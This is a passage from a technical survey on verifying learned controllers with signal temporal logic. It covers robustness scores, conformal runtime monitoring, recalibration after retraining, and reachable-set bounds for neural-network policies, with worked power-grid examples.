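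The range from the nominal value to the limit is 0.05 pu for voltage and 0.20 Hz for frequency, so the scaled scores are 0.4 and 0.3. Frequency is closer to its limit relative to its range. The combined score of 0.3 guarantees the same verdict as long as the voltage moves by less than 0.015 pu and the frequency by less than 0.06 Hz. The result depends on the chosen ranges, so an engineer has to record them with the score.

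Distance between signals also differs from distance in load. On the example line from the previous section, the policy with up to 0.5 pu of reactive power keeps the voltage at 1.0 pu at loads of both 1.2 and 1.9 pu, so the score against "always at least 0.95" is +0.05 at each. But the load can rise by 0.98 pu before the voltage falls to 0.95 pu in the first case, and by only 0.28 pu in the second.

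Donzé and Maler use a simulation model to calculate how fast the score changes with a parameter such as load. That rate wouldn't reveal the difference here either, because the policy keeps the voltage constant and the rate is therefore zero at both loads.

### Averaged and smoothed scores

Several researchers replace the minimum and maximum, often because they want software to search for control actions that raise the score. A controller that plans ahead using the standard score has to solve an optimisation problem with integer variables. Hirose, Mochiyama and Susuki (2026), in *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems*, describe such problems as hard to solve, especially at large scale. For an AC-DC converter with current and voltage limits, they avoid the integer variables by predicting how the score itself evolves.

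Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) use averages instead. If the requirement contains no "or", their planning problem becomes a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. An average also reflects how long a dip lasts. However, its sign no longer shows whether the trajectory meets the requirement. In the voltage example, the five predicate scores average +0.018, although the voltage fell below its limit.

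Under the ordinary "eventually" rule, a voltage that returns to 0.98 pu after one second scores the same as one that returns after two. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) introduces operators that average over the time window, so the earlier recovery scores higher. Because this score combines volts and seconds, it is useful for ranking test runs but hard to interpret as a margin.

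Smoothing keeps the idea of a worst instant but gives some weight to the others. A common formula for a smooth minimum of scores ρ₁ to ρₙ is

−(1/k) ln( e^(−kρ₁) + … + e^(−kρₙ) )

where a larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum. For the five readings in the example and k = 100, the result is −0.021 instead of −0.020. The reading at 0.93 pu has 93% of the weight and the other four share the rest. Training software can therefore see how a change at any reading would affect the score, whereas the true minimum responds only to the worst one.

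If k is too small, the smooth minimum can have the wrong sign. At k = 20, five readings of 1.00 pu score −0.03, which indicates a violation, although all five are 0.05 pu above the lower limit. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains neural-network controllers with a smooth score that avoids this error because it is positive exactly when the signal satisfies the requirement.

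### Time robustness

Donzé and Maler also define a score in seconds, called time robustness. It measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes, where an event is an instant at which a predicate becomes true or false. At each instant, the calculation finds how long the predicate has already had its present truth value, if events may come later, or how long it will keep that value, if they may come earlier. The result is positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The rules for "not", "and" and the time operators then combine these durations just as they combine ordinary scores.

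In the voltage example, suppose each reading holds until the next one. The voltage falls below 0.95 pu at 2 seconds and recovers at 3 seconds. It must recover by 4 seconds, so the recovery could come up to 1 second later without a violation. The time robustness against delay is therefore 1 second.

A score measured in time is useful to anyone setting a relay delay or checking how quickly a controller responds. It also distinguishes signals that have the same ordinary score. Donzé and Maler show three such signals for an "eventually" requirement. One is positive for much of the window, one has a short spike, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. A slight delay would make the third signal fail.

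Time robustness ignores how far the voltage is above or below its limit, so a recovery to 0.951 pu counts as much as a recovery to 1.00 pu. Its value can also jump when the signal crosses the limit. Donzé and Maler's combined version shows the trade-off between delay and voltage margin by measuring how much delay the signal can tolerate while keeping a chosen margin. If the voltage in the example has to recover to 0.97 pu instead of 0.95 pu, it does so only at 4 seconds, and the tolerable delay drops from 1 second to zero.

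### The cost of scoring

The simplest program calculates a score for every part of the formula at every reading, searching the whole time window each time. Koll and colleagues report that the running time of one such program is proportional to n · m · c, where n is the number of readings, m the number of parts in the formula and c the largest number of readings in any window. A PMU that reports 50 times a second produces 4.32 million readings a day. A ten-second window contains about 500 readings, so scoring a single "eventually" over a day of data takes over two billion comparisons.

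Donzé and colleagues make the number of operations independent of window length. As the window slides forward, their program keeps a short list of readings that could still become the maximum. When a new reading arrives, the program deletes every earlier reading that is lower, because any later window that contains the earlier reading also contains the new one. In the voltage example, the program deletes the reading of 0.93 as soon as 0.96 arrives. Each reading enters and leaves the list at most once, so the day of PMU data takes roughly ten million operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The same method finds the minimum for "always", and a related one handles "until".

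### Recent extensions

Unlike STL, first-order logic can express the requirement that a signal settles at a constant level not known in advance, because it allows phrases such as "there is a level r such that". Chalupa and colleagues give the first robustness score for the full first-order logic of signals. In their example, a signal must come within 0.5 of some constant level in at most 10 time units and stay there for 8. The best level for any 8-unit window is halfway between the signal's highest and lowest values, so the score is 0.5 minus half the signal's range in the steadiest window. A signal that settles perfectly scores 0.5, and one that varies between 1.75 and 3.0 in its steadiest window scores 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125.

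Such a score could detect the faulty policy from the previous section, which makes the voltage alternate between 0.949 and 1.019 pu every second. This voltage scores +0.069 against the requirement to recover to 0.95 pu within two seconds, but 0.005 − 0.035 = −0.030 against a requirement to settle within 0.005 pu of some level. Chalupa and colleagues have also built a prototype that calculates scores for requirements with a bounded response time while a system runs.

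Das and colleagues relate signals to disturbances by defining resilience as the largest disturbance a system can tolerate from a given starting state and still satisfy the requirement. Their method calculates how far a disturbance of a given size could push the signal from its undisturbed course, then searches for the largest disturbance that still leaves the requirement satisfied. This gives a lower bound on resilience, mainly for linear systems, and extends to nonlinear ones under further assumptions.

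The heated room from the first section shows how resilience differs from the score. Suppose the room is steady at 20 °C with the heater at constant power, and the temperature must stay at or above 18 °C. The score is 2 °C no matter how long the requirement lasts. With the earlier values of 4 °C per kilowatt for the walls and 0.5 kilowatt-hours per degree for the room, an unexpected heat loss of 1 kW lowers the temperature by 1.57 °C in one hour and 3.46 °C in four. The room can therefore tolerate a loss of 1.27 kW for one hour but only 0.58 kW for four. This calculation requires a model of the room and of any policy that adjusts the heater.

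Koll and colleagues show how to score a signal without revealing it, for cases where a designer wants to keep a system's output secret and a testing company wants to keep its requirements secret. They use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for calculating with private inputs, so that both sides learn the score and nothing else about the other's data. A vendor of learned grid controllers and a utility could use the same arrangement. The method works only on complete recordings, and its security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol. In the experiments, private scoring did not increase the number of tests needed to find a fault.

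### Scoring a learned controller

Calculating a score takes only a requirement and a recorded signal. Donzé and colleagues note that this makes monitoring suitable for black boxes, including systems whose developers want to protect their designs. The calculation is the same for a PID controller, a neural network with secret weights, or a policy that has just changed. An operator can also score old recordings against a new requirement.

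The score reflects only what happened during the trajectory. The original and retrained policies from the previous section, for example, both score +0.05 at a load of 1.2 pu despite their different margins. A week with light loads and few disturbances can give almost any policy a good score. Scores from before and after an update are therefore comparable only if the two periods had similar loads and disturbances, or if engineers replay the same disturbances in simulation.

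Averaging scores over many runs can also hide violations. Suppose one policy scores +0.04 in 60% of runs and −0.01 in the rest, while another scores +0.01 every time. The first has the higher average, 0.02 against 0.01, but violates the requirement in 40% of runs. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) therefore train their policies to maximise the probability of satisfying the requirement and report the average score only as an additional measure.

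Training a policy on the score doesn't guarantee good scores later. Liu and colleagues point out that training may stop at a mediocre policy, and that a policy that satisfies the requirement on its training data may still fail from a new starting state. They therefore add constraints that the controller must obey in both training and operation. Ruling out violations from every starting state in a given range requires a model of the plant and bounds on what the policy can do.

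## Forecasting the score before the time window closes

If a feeder must stay at or above 0.95 pu for the next ten seconds, the requirement's robustness degree (the signed score from the previous section) is final only when the ten seconds are over, because most of the readings it depends on do not exist yet. An operator who waits for the final score learns of a violation too late to prevent it. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate*, call this problem fundamental because it affects every requirement about future readings.

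An engineer can rewrite the requirement so that it depends only on past readings, track the scores that are still possible, or predict the missing readings.

### Requirements about the past

Past-time STL uses the same scoring rules, but its time windows cover the past instead of the future, so "always in the next ten seconds" becomes "always in the last ten seconds". Hoxha, Schön and colleagues note in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) that this suits monitoring during operation because the calculation needs only a finite history and no prediction.

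The past-time score is exact, but it is available only once the time window has closed. In the voltage dip from the previous section, the first three readings were 1.00, 0.97 and 0.93 pu, one second apart. At 1 second, the requirement "at least 0.95 pu over the last two seconds" still scored +0.02. At 2 seconds it scored −0.02, the same score the forward-looking version assigns to time zero.

A stricter limit gives an earlier warning. With a limit of 0.98 pu instead of 0.95, the score is already −0.01 at 1 second, before the dip. But the alarm also sounds when the voltage stays between 0.95 and 0.98 pu, which is harmless. Past-time scores are better suited to record-keeping and to triggering a backup controller after a violation.

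### An interval of possible scores

A monitor can also start scoring immediately and calculate how much the missing readings could still change the result. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) does this by giving each missing reading the lowest and highest scores it could have, then applying the usual minimum and maximum rules to both. The resulting interval contains every score the finished signal could get.

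Under the requirement that allowed short dips, the voltage at each of the first three steps must be at least 0.95 pu or recover to that level within two seconds. If the voltage can be anywhere from 0 to 1.20 pu, a missing reading can score anywhere from −0.95 to +0.25.

When the reading of 0.93 pu arrives at 2 seconds, the step at 0 seconds has all its readings and scores +0.05. The step at 1 second is waiting for one more reading and will score at least +0.02. The step at 2 seconds will score at least −0.02. Taking the lowest of the three lower ends and the lowest of the three upper ends gives a range from −0.02 to +0.05. The outcome is still open because the range includes both negative and positive scores.

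The next reading, 0.96 pu, fixes the score for the step at 1 second at +0.02 and raises the lower end for the step at 2 seconds to +0.01. The score for the whole requirement is now between +0.01 and +0.02, so the signal will satisfy it whatever happens in the last second.

| Latest reading | Step at 0 s | Step at 1 s | Step at 2 s | Whole requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 pu at 1 s | +0.05 to +0.25 | +0.02 to +0.25 | −0.95 to +0.25 | −0.95 to +0.25 |
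| 0.93 pu at 2 s | +0.05 | +0.02 to +0.25 | −0.02 to +0.25 | −0.02 to +0.05 |
| 0.96 pu at 3 s | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 to +0.25 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| 0.98 pu at 4 s | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

The interval is less helpful for a plain safety limit such as "always at least 0.95 pu", because it can confirm a violation early but cannot rule one out early. Its upper end drops to −0.02 when the reading of 0.93 pu arrives, which proves a violation two seconds before the window closes. Its lower end stays at −0.95 until the last reading, because the voltage could still collapse. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes the interval as the range of scores reachable under any continuation of the signal, including those the plant could never produce.

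Deshmukh and colleagues used the intervals mainly to stop simulations as soon as the verdict was certain. This saved 10 to 20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments and added less than 1% in overhead. The intervals remain valid when the owner retrains the controller, because computing them requires no assumptions about what the controller will do next.

### Forecasting and correcting the forecast

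A forecast can give a useful answer before the interval does, but it can be wrong. A predictor, often a neural network, reads the voltages so far and produces the next ten seconds. Software then scores the recorded and predicted readings together. Conformal prediction is a way to put an error bound with a stated coverage rate on any predictor, using held-out data. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to STL scores as follows:

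1. **Collect runs.** Record many independent runs of the closed loop. Train the predictor on some and hold back the others for calibration.
2. **Measure the errors.** In each calibration run, forecast the score from the readings up to the chosen moment, then subtract the score that the run actually got. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. **Take a high quantile.** Sort the K errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate δ, take the error in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
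4. **Correct the forecast.** During operation, subtract that error from each forecast score. The result is a lower bound on the true score.

With 99 calibration runs and 95% coverage, (99 + 1) × 0.95 is 95, so the correction is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.03 pu and the forecast score is +0.04, the lower bound is +0.01. If the forecast is +0.02, the lower bound is −0.01, which means that the method cannot rule out a violation at 95% coverage, not that it predicts one.

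The rule works because the new run comes from the same closed loop as the calibration runs. If all 100 errors are ranked together, the new one is equally likely to take any place, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. This argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so a poor predictor still gives a valid bound, but with a large correction. At 95% coverage, the rule needs at least 19 calibration runs. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of calibration errors, so there is no finite bound.

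Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect version, which bounds the error in every future reading and calculates the worst score those bounds allow. The bounds show which part of a requirement is at risk, and when. But this method divides the permitted failure rate among the future steps. With 200 steps and 95% coverage, the bound at each step may fail in only 0.025% of runs, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 without the division. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues avoid the division by scaling the errors at each step and ranking only the largest one from each run.

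When the requirement changes, the engineer can keep the same trajectory predictor and rescore the recorded calibration runs. Hoxha and colleagues calibrate only once for past-time requirements in which a monitor has to estimate distances and speeds from camera images. They calibrate a fixed set of simple formulas, and the correction then covers any combination of them with "and" and "or" because, as with sensor errors, combining scores this way cannot magnify an error. The guarantee held in tests on recorded Waymo driving data.

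Missing inputs are a separate problem. Damera and colleagues point out that when a sensor drops out, an ordinary recurrent network's output can change from "safe" to "unsafe" without warning. Their network has a third possible output, "unknown". If it uses only logic gates of a suitable type, losing an input can change the output to "unknown" but never to its opposite. The original output could still be wrong, so this method complements a calibrated error bound.

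### What 95% coverage means

The 95% coverage is an average over runs and is not guaranteed for the present state. Suppose 90% of runs are calm and 10% are stormy. A bound that holds in every calm run and half of the stormy ones has 95% coverage overall, but only 50% in stormy runs. Runs close to a limit may be the unusual ones in which the predictor does badly.

The 95% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 runs, the true coverage of a particular set typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points, in either direction. An engineer can instead require, say, 95% certainty that the set being used gives at least the stated coverage. For K calibration runs, a common formula for this lowers the permitted failure rate by √(ln 20 / 2K) before taking the quantile. At 95% coverage, the formula gives no bound with fewer than 600 runs.

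A bound calibrated for one moment in a run may fail in 5% of runs at any given moment, so a display that updates every second will be wrong at some point in more than 5% of runs. Hoxha and colleagues therefore distinguish a guarantee that holds at a randomly chosen time from one that holds throughout a run. Ranking runs by their largest error gives the stronger, whole-run guarantee, but usually requires a larger correction.

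### Tests with neural-network controllers

Lindemann and colleagues tested two neural-network controllers that steer a simulated car through a long left turn. The car had to stay within a set distance of the lane's centre. With 200 calibration runs per controller and a 95% target, the lower bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. The correction was smaller for one controller, possibly because its driving varied less and was easier to predict.

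Their other test used a simulated F-16 fighter with conventional controllers. The monitor forecast whether the aircraft would drop below 750 metres within the next two seconds (200 steps), and the bound held in 96 of 100 runs. Errors in the predicted altitude grew with the length of the forecast, so a longer warning requires a larger correction. Two seconds would be enough for a battery inverter to react, but not for the manually switched reactors described earlier, which took 30 seconds.

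A forecast can also change what the controller does. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning to set the throttle of a simulated F-16. They added a conformal filter that forecasts the score 0.6 seconds ahead and picks a throttle setting whose worst-case score is safe, or the best setting if none is safe. In the hardest of four scenarios, the airspeed had to stay within 2% of its target for the last five seconds, despite a changed aircraft model, sensor noise, delays and a sudden new target. The policy alone succeeded in 60% of 20 runs. A simple limit on throttle changes raised this to 75%, and the conformal filter raised it to 95%. In normal conditions all three met the requirement, but the conformal filter increased the time taken to settle at a new target from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds.

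The experiment supports a weaker guarantee than the "strong probabilistic guarantee" Beirami and Islam describe. Their correction had 70% coverage for a single step of 0.1 seconds, and the filter chains six steps. If the errors were independent, all six would stay within the correction 12% of the time. They also calibrated the correction in normal conditions with the filter off, so the calibration data came from a different closed loop than the runs it had to cover.

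### Why retraining breaks the guarantee

Retraining the controller causes the same mismatch. The calibration runs used the old controller, so a run under the new one is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

The lower bound can fail when the policy is retrained, as the example line from earlier sections shows. The load is 1.2 pu and will rise to 2.0 pu over the next ten seconds, with the voltage settling quickly at each level. Under the original policy, the lowest voltage is 0.99 pu and the score is +0.04. A predictor trained on that policy forecasts +0.04, and subtracting the correction of 0.03 gives a lower bound of +0.01. The retrained policy, limited to 0.3 pu of reactive power, produces the same readings at a load of 1.2 pu, so the bound is still +0.01. But as the load rises, the voltage falls to 0.92 pu, and the true score is −0.03.

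The problem also arises when a controller uses its own error bound. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a quantity x must stay at or above zero. The engineer's model with control action u is dx/dt = u, but the real system follows dx/dt = −(1 + x)u. The calibration policy keeps u negative, so x rises and every run is safe. The engineer then installs a controller that uses the measured model error as a safety allowance. When x reaches zero, this controller makes u strongly positive, which would raise x in the model but pushes it below zero in the real system. The calibration measured the error correctly only for the old policy's actions.

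### Recalibrating after an update

The most direct remedy is to collect new runs under the new policy and repeat the ranking. For 95% coverage this takes at least 19 runs, or 600 with the formula above, and the runs must include the loads and disturbances that the policy will face. Until these runs are collected, the operator has no valid conformal bound. Simulation can produce runs faster, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator and not necessarily to the real system.

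Recalibration alone isn't enough if the controller keeps a safety distance based on the bound, because a new bound changes the policy, which changes the errors again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by adding an allowance for the next change of policy. If r is the present safety distance and q the newly measured error quantile, and q is the smaller of the two, the next distance is

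r_next = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

where κ limits how much a change in the safety distance can alter the errors through the policy. The formula requires κ to be less than 1, and engineers have to derive it from a model or estimate it.

The method was tested on a car planning its path near a pedestrian who reacts to it, with 1,000 new runs after each update. Coverage stayed at the 90% target. With recalibration but no allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early updates and recovered only once the policy had settled. Keeping the first calibration also left coverage near zero.

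In a second simulation, a quadcopter with a learned policy and a safety filter flew among five others with learned policies. The safety distance started at 8 metres. The first 200 runs gave an error quantile of about 1.31 metres, but with κ at 0.6 the formula reduced the distance only to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or 3.82 metres. The distance did not reach about 1 metre until the fifth update, and coverage stayed above 90% throughout. This test is weak evidence about collisions, because even the methods with no valid guarantee had no collisions. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly changed their behaviour when the policy changed. The proof that the distance converges requires κ below one third, so it did not cover this experiment.

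### Allowing for a limited shift

Zhao and colleagues keep the old calibration runs and choose a higher quantile. The engineer states an upper limit ε on the total variation distance between the old and new behaviour, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. The correction is then the calibration error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 runs and 95% coverage, ε = 0.02 moves the correction from the 95th to the 97th smallest error, and ε = 0.04 moves it to the largest. At ε = 0.05, no number of runs gives a finite bound.

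On the example line, the two policies behave identically until the load passes 1.52 pu. If that happens in 3% of windows, the shift is at most 0.03 and the 98th smallest error is enough for 95% coverage. Even then, the 5% of windows where the forecast is allowed to fail could include every window in which the policies differ. If the load passes 1.52 pu in 20% of windows, the shift could be as large as 0.2, and the method can't guarantee 95% coverage.

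*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) illustrates the method with simulated F-16 altitudes, a five-step forecast and an 80% target. The shift was an increase in random noise, and the estimated distance between the old and new conditions was 0.142. With 2,000 calibration runs, only the corrected bound reached the target. Estimating the distance took 1,000 runs from each condition. An engineer who already has 1,000 runs under a new policy could use them to recalibrate instead, so the method is most useful when the engineer can bound the shift from other knowledge.

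### Adaptive and reweighted bounds

Adaptive methods adjust the correction as results arrive. For 95% coverage, one simple version raises the correction by 0.0095 pu whenever the bound fails and lowers it by 0.0005 pu whenever the bound holds, so the changes cancel when the bound fails in one window in 20. This version needs no new calibration set and no estimate of the shift, but it raises the correction only after the bound has failed. In the retraining example, the correction has to grow from 0.03 to about 0.07 pu. If the same rise in load keeps recurring, that takes four or five failures, and in the first of them the voltage falls below its limit while the bound is still positive.

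*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one such method guarantees only the long-run average failure rate. An operator who retrains every month could therefore have a cluster of failures after each update and still meet the target over the year.

Reweighting instead gives more influence to the old runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. This saves data when the policies overlap, but the engineer has to estimate the ratio of each run's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) warn that errors in that estimate can reduce coverage. If the new policy always gives commands that the old one never gave, the engineer can't learn what those commands will do by reweighting the old runs.

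## Bounding where a neural-network policy can take the system

An engineer who has a model of the plant and the policy's weights can calculate a bound that permits no failures, whereas a calibrated forecast permits a stated share of them. The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can reach within a given time, from a given set of starting states and under a given set of disturbances. If it contains no forbidden state, then according to the model no run under those conditions can violate a limit, even if nobody has simulated that run.

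Software can rarely compute this set exactly. It computes an over-approximation instead, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and usually larger than it. The margin is the smallest distance between the over-approximation and the forbidden region at any time up to the horizon T:

margin = min over t ≤ T of dist(R_t, forbidden region)

where R_t is the over-approximation at time t. Suppose a feeder's voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 pu, and R_t covers 0.962 to 1.031 pu over the next ten seconds. The margin is 0.012 pu on the low side and 0.019 pu on the high side. It is a policy margin, because the calculation keeps the installed policy in charge. The true margin is at least as large, since the calculated set is too big. If the calculated set touches the forbidden region, the system may still be safe, but the calculation can't show it.

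### The loop

The calculation repeats four steps:

1. **Enclose the present state.** A meter that reads 1.000 pu and is accurate to 0.002 pu gives a range from 0.998 to 1.002 pu. A state without a sensor needs a wider range.
2. **Bound the network's output.** The software finds a range that contains every command the policy could give for any state in the enclosure.
3. **Advance the plant.** It applies the plant model to all of those states, commands and disturbances at once. The result should also cover the time between two control updates, because the system could cross a limit and return before the next one.
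4. **Measure the distance and repeat.** The new set becomes the starting set for the next step.

Because the set covers every run, it can reveal behaviour that a steady-state calculation misses. The policy described earlier makes the voltage alternate between 0.949 and 1.019 pu. Any valid over-approximation contains both voltages, including the lower one, which is below the 0.95 pu limit.

The loop's weakness is that each step starts from a set that is already too large. How fast the excess grows depends mostly on how the software does the second step.

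### Intervals and lines

A small example shows how much the method matters. Let x be a deviation from a target, with a limit of 1 in either direction, and let the plant follow

x_next = 1.2x − u

Without control, x grows by 20% at each step. The policy is a network of two ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The policy computes u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so the true closed loop is x_next = 1.2x − u = 0.2x. If x starts within 0.1 of zero, it is within 0.0008 of zero after three steps.

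Interval bounds keep only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. If x is within r of zero, each neuron outputs something between 0 and r, so u lies between −r and r. The method then combines the worst x with the worst u, x = r and u = −r, although the policy never pushes x away from the target. The radius of the next set is therefore 1.2r + r, or 2.2r. Starting from 0.1, the radius grows to 0.22, 0.48 and 1.06, passing the limit at the third step.

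Linear bounds keep track of how u depends on x. For x between −r and r, the output of ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + r)/2 and above the line x/2. The second neuron has the same two lines with −x in place of x. Subtracting one neuron from the other gives

x − r/2 ≤ u ≤ x + r/2

Most of the 1.2x in the plant equation now cancels. The next state lies within r/2 of 0.2x, so the new radius is at most 0.7r. After three steps the bound is 0.034.

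CROWN, a widely used method, bounds the output of networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output, bounding each neuron's activation function with a line above and a line below, until two linear functions of the network's input enclose the output. A linear function over a box reaches its maximum and minimum at corners, so the final bounds are quick to compute.

The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1. In the example, a slope of 0 multiplies the radius by 1.2 at each step, so the calculated set crosses the limit at step 13. A slope of 0.7 multiplies the radius by 0.5 at each step, so the set shrinks. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called α-CROWN, which searches for good slopes automatically.

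| Method | Factor per step | Radius at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True closed loop | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| Lines, slope 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Lines, slope 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.034 |
| Lines, slope 0 | 1.2 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.173 |
| Intervals | 2.2 | 0.220 | 0.484 | 1.065 |

The true margin over three steps is 0.9, because x is closest to the limit at the start. Lines with a slope of 0.5 or 0.7 give exactly this margin, while intervals give none. The plant and the policy are the same in each case, so the calculated margin shrinks only because of the method.

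Splitting the starting range also helps. For positive x, the first neuron passes its input through and the second outputs zero, so u is exactly x. For negative x, the neurons swap roles and u is again exactly x. Two linear calculations, one for each half, therefore recover the true factor of 0.2. However, the amount of computation rises quickly with the number of states, since halving the range of each of 12 states makes 4,096 pieces.

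The linear bounds with a slope of 0.5 also cover every step after the third. They show that every state within 0.1 of zero moves to within 0.07 of zero. This is inside the starting range, so the loop can never leave that range, and the margin of 0.9 holds for all time. Such a range is called an invariant set.

### Curved plants and rotating sets

The example plant is linear, but the equations of most real plants contain products of variables, sines or fractions. A Taylor model encloses a nonlinear function with a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. For e^x with x within 0.1 of zero, the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 is accurate to 0.0002. With x within 1 of zero, the error reaches 0.22, over a thousand times more. Wide sets therefore produce large errors, which make the next set wider.

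Enclosing the solution of a differential equation takes one more step, because the solution isn't known in advance. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The software builds a polynomial approximation of the solution over a short time step, picks a trial interval for the error, and substitutes both into the equation. If the resulting error fits inside the trial interval, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, the software enlarges the interval and repeats the check.

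The shape used to enclose the reachable states also affects how tight the bound is. Suppose a system has two state variables, and a square set of starting states rotates by 45 degrees at each step, as in an undamped oscillation. If the software replaces the rotated square with an upright box that encloses it at every step, the box becomes 1.41 times as wide each time. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

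A zonotope avoids this growth. It consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1, so it can turn and stretch without a new box. It also records which quantities move together. In the scalar example, write the starting state as 0.1α. The linear bounds give u = 0.1α + 0.05β, where β stands for the error of the lines. The next state is

0.12α − 0.1α − 0.05β = 0.02α − 0.05β

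which lies within 0.07 of zero, as before. The cancellation works because both terms contain the same α. Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the factors, which lets them follow curved shapes.

A poor choice of polynomial gives a loose bound even when the set shape is good. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compared Taylor polynomials, which match the function at the centre of the set, with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit it over the whole set, and kept everything else the same. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the degree-10 Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree was 1.3 times as wide.

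The difference was smaller in closed loops but could still determine whether the tool proved the requirement. For an oscillator with nonlinear damping, the Taylor sets blew up at step 17 of 100, and the tool returned "unknown". With Chebyshev sets, it completed all 100 steps and proved the requirement. The system never violated the requirement in 50,000 simulated runs, so the "unknown" came from the Taylor polynomial. The Chebyshev version could typically handle starting ranges 7 to 22% wider, and up to 67% wider for one benchmark with a neural-network controller. It offers no advantage for ReLU policies, which are piecewise linear.

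### Why exact answers are hard

An exact calculation would remove the excess, but its computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed on-off pattern. An exact method has to account for every pattern that the input range allows. Thirty neurons that the range leaves undecided can have about a billion patterns, although good solvers rule out most of them in groups. Giraud and colleagues describe the standard formulation, an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable for each undecided neuron.

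Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) note in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. If an unsafe input exists, a short certificate can prove it, but no known algorithm can determine in polynomial time, for every network, whether such an input exists.

The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. The puzzle 3-SAT gives a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 mean true and 0 mean false. The expression

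1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For a between 0 and 1, the expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Now build a network that adds up the first expression for all m conditions and subtracts the second for every variable. Its output can reach m only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any such network reaches m would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

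This result concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are much easier. It also covers only one pass through the network, whereas a calculation over ten control steps involves ten copies of every neuron.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests tools for closed loops with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. A tool can prove that the requirement holds, find a violation or leave the question undecided. The table shows some of the results, with computing times in seconds.

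| Benchmark and horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | undecided | – |
| Navigation, standard policy, 6 s | 412 | 135 | undecided | – |
| Navigation, robust policy, 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Single pendulum, 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violation |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | undecided | – | undecided | – |

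*immrax assumed that the controller acts continuously. A dash means no reported result.

The cruise-control policy has to keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes. All four tools proved that it does so for five seconds, and each took less than five seconds to finish. A calculation this fast could in principle provide a margin during operation. The quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, has 12 state variables, and its fastest proof took more than six times as long as the flight it covers. A calculation this slow is useful only in advance, for a range of starting states that engineers expect.

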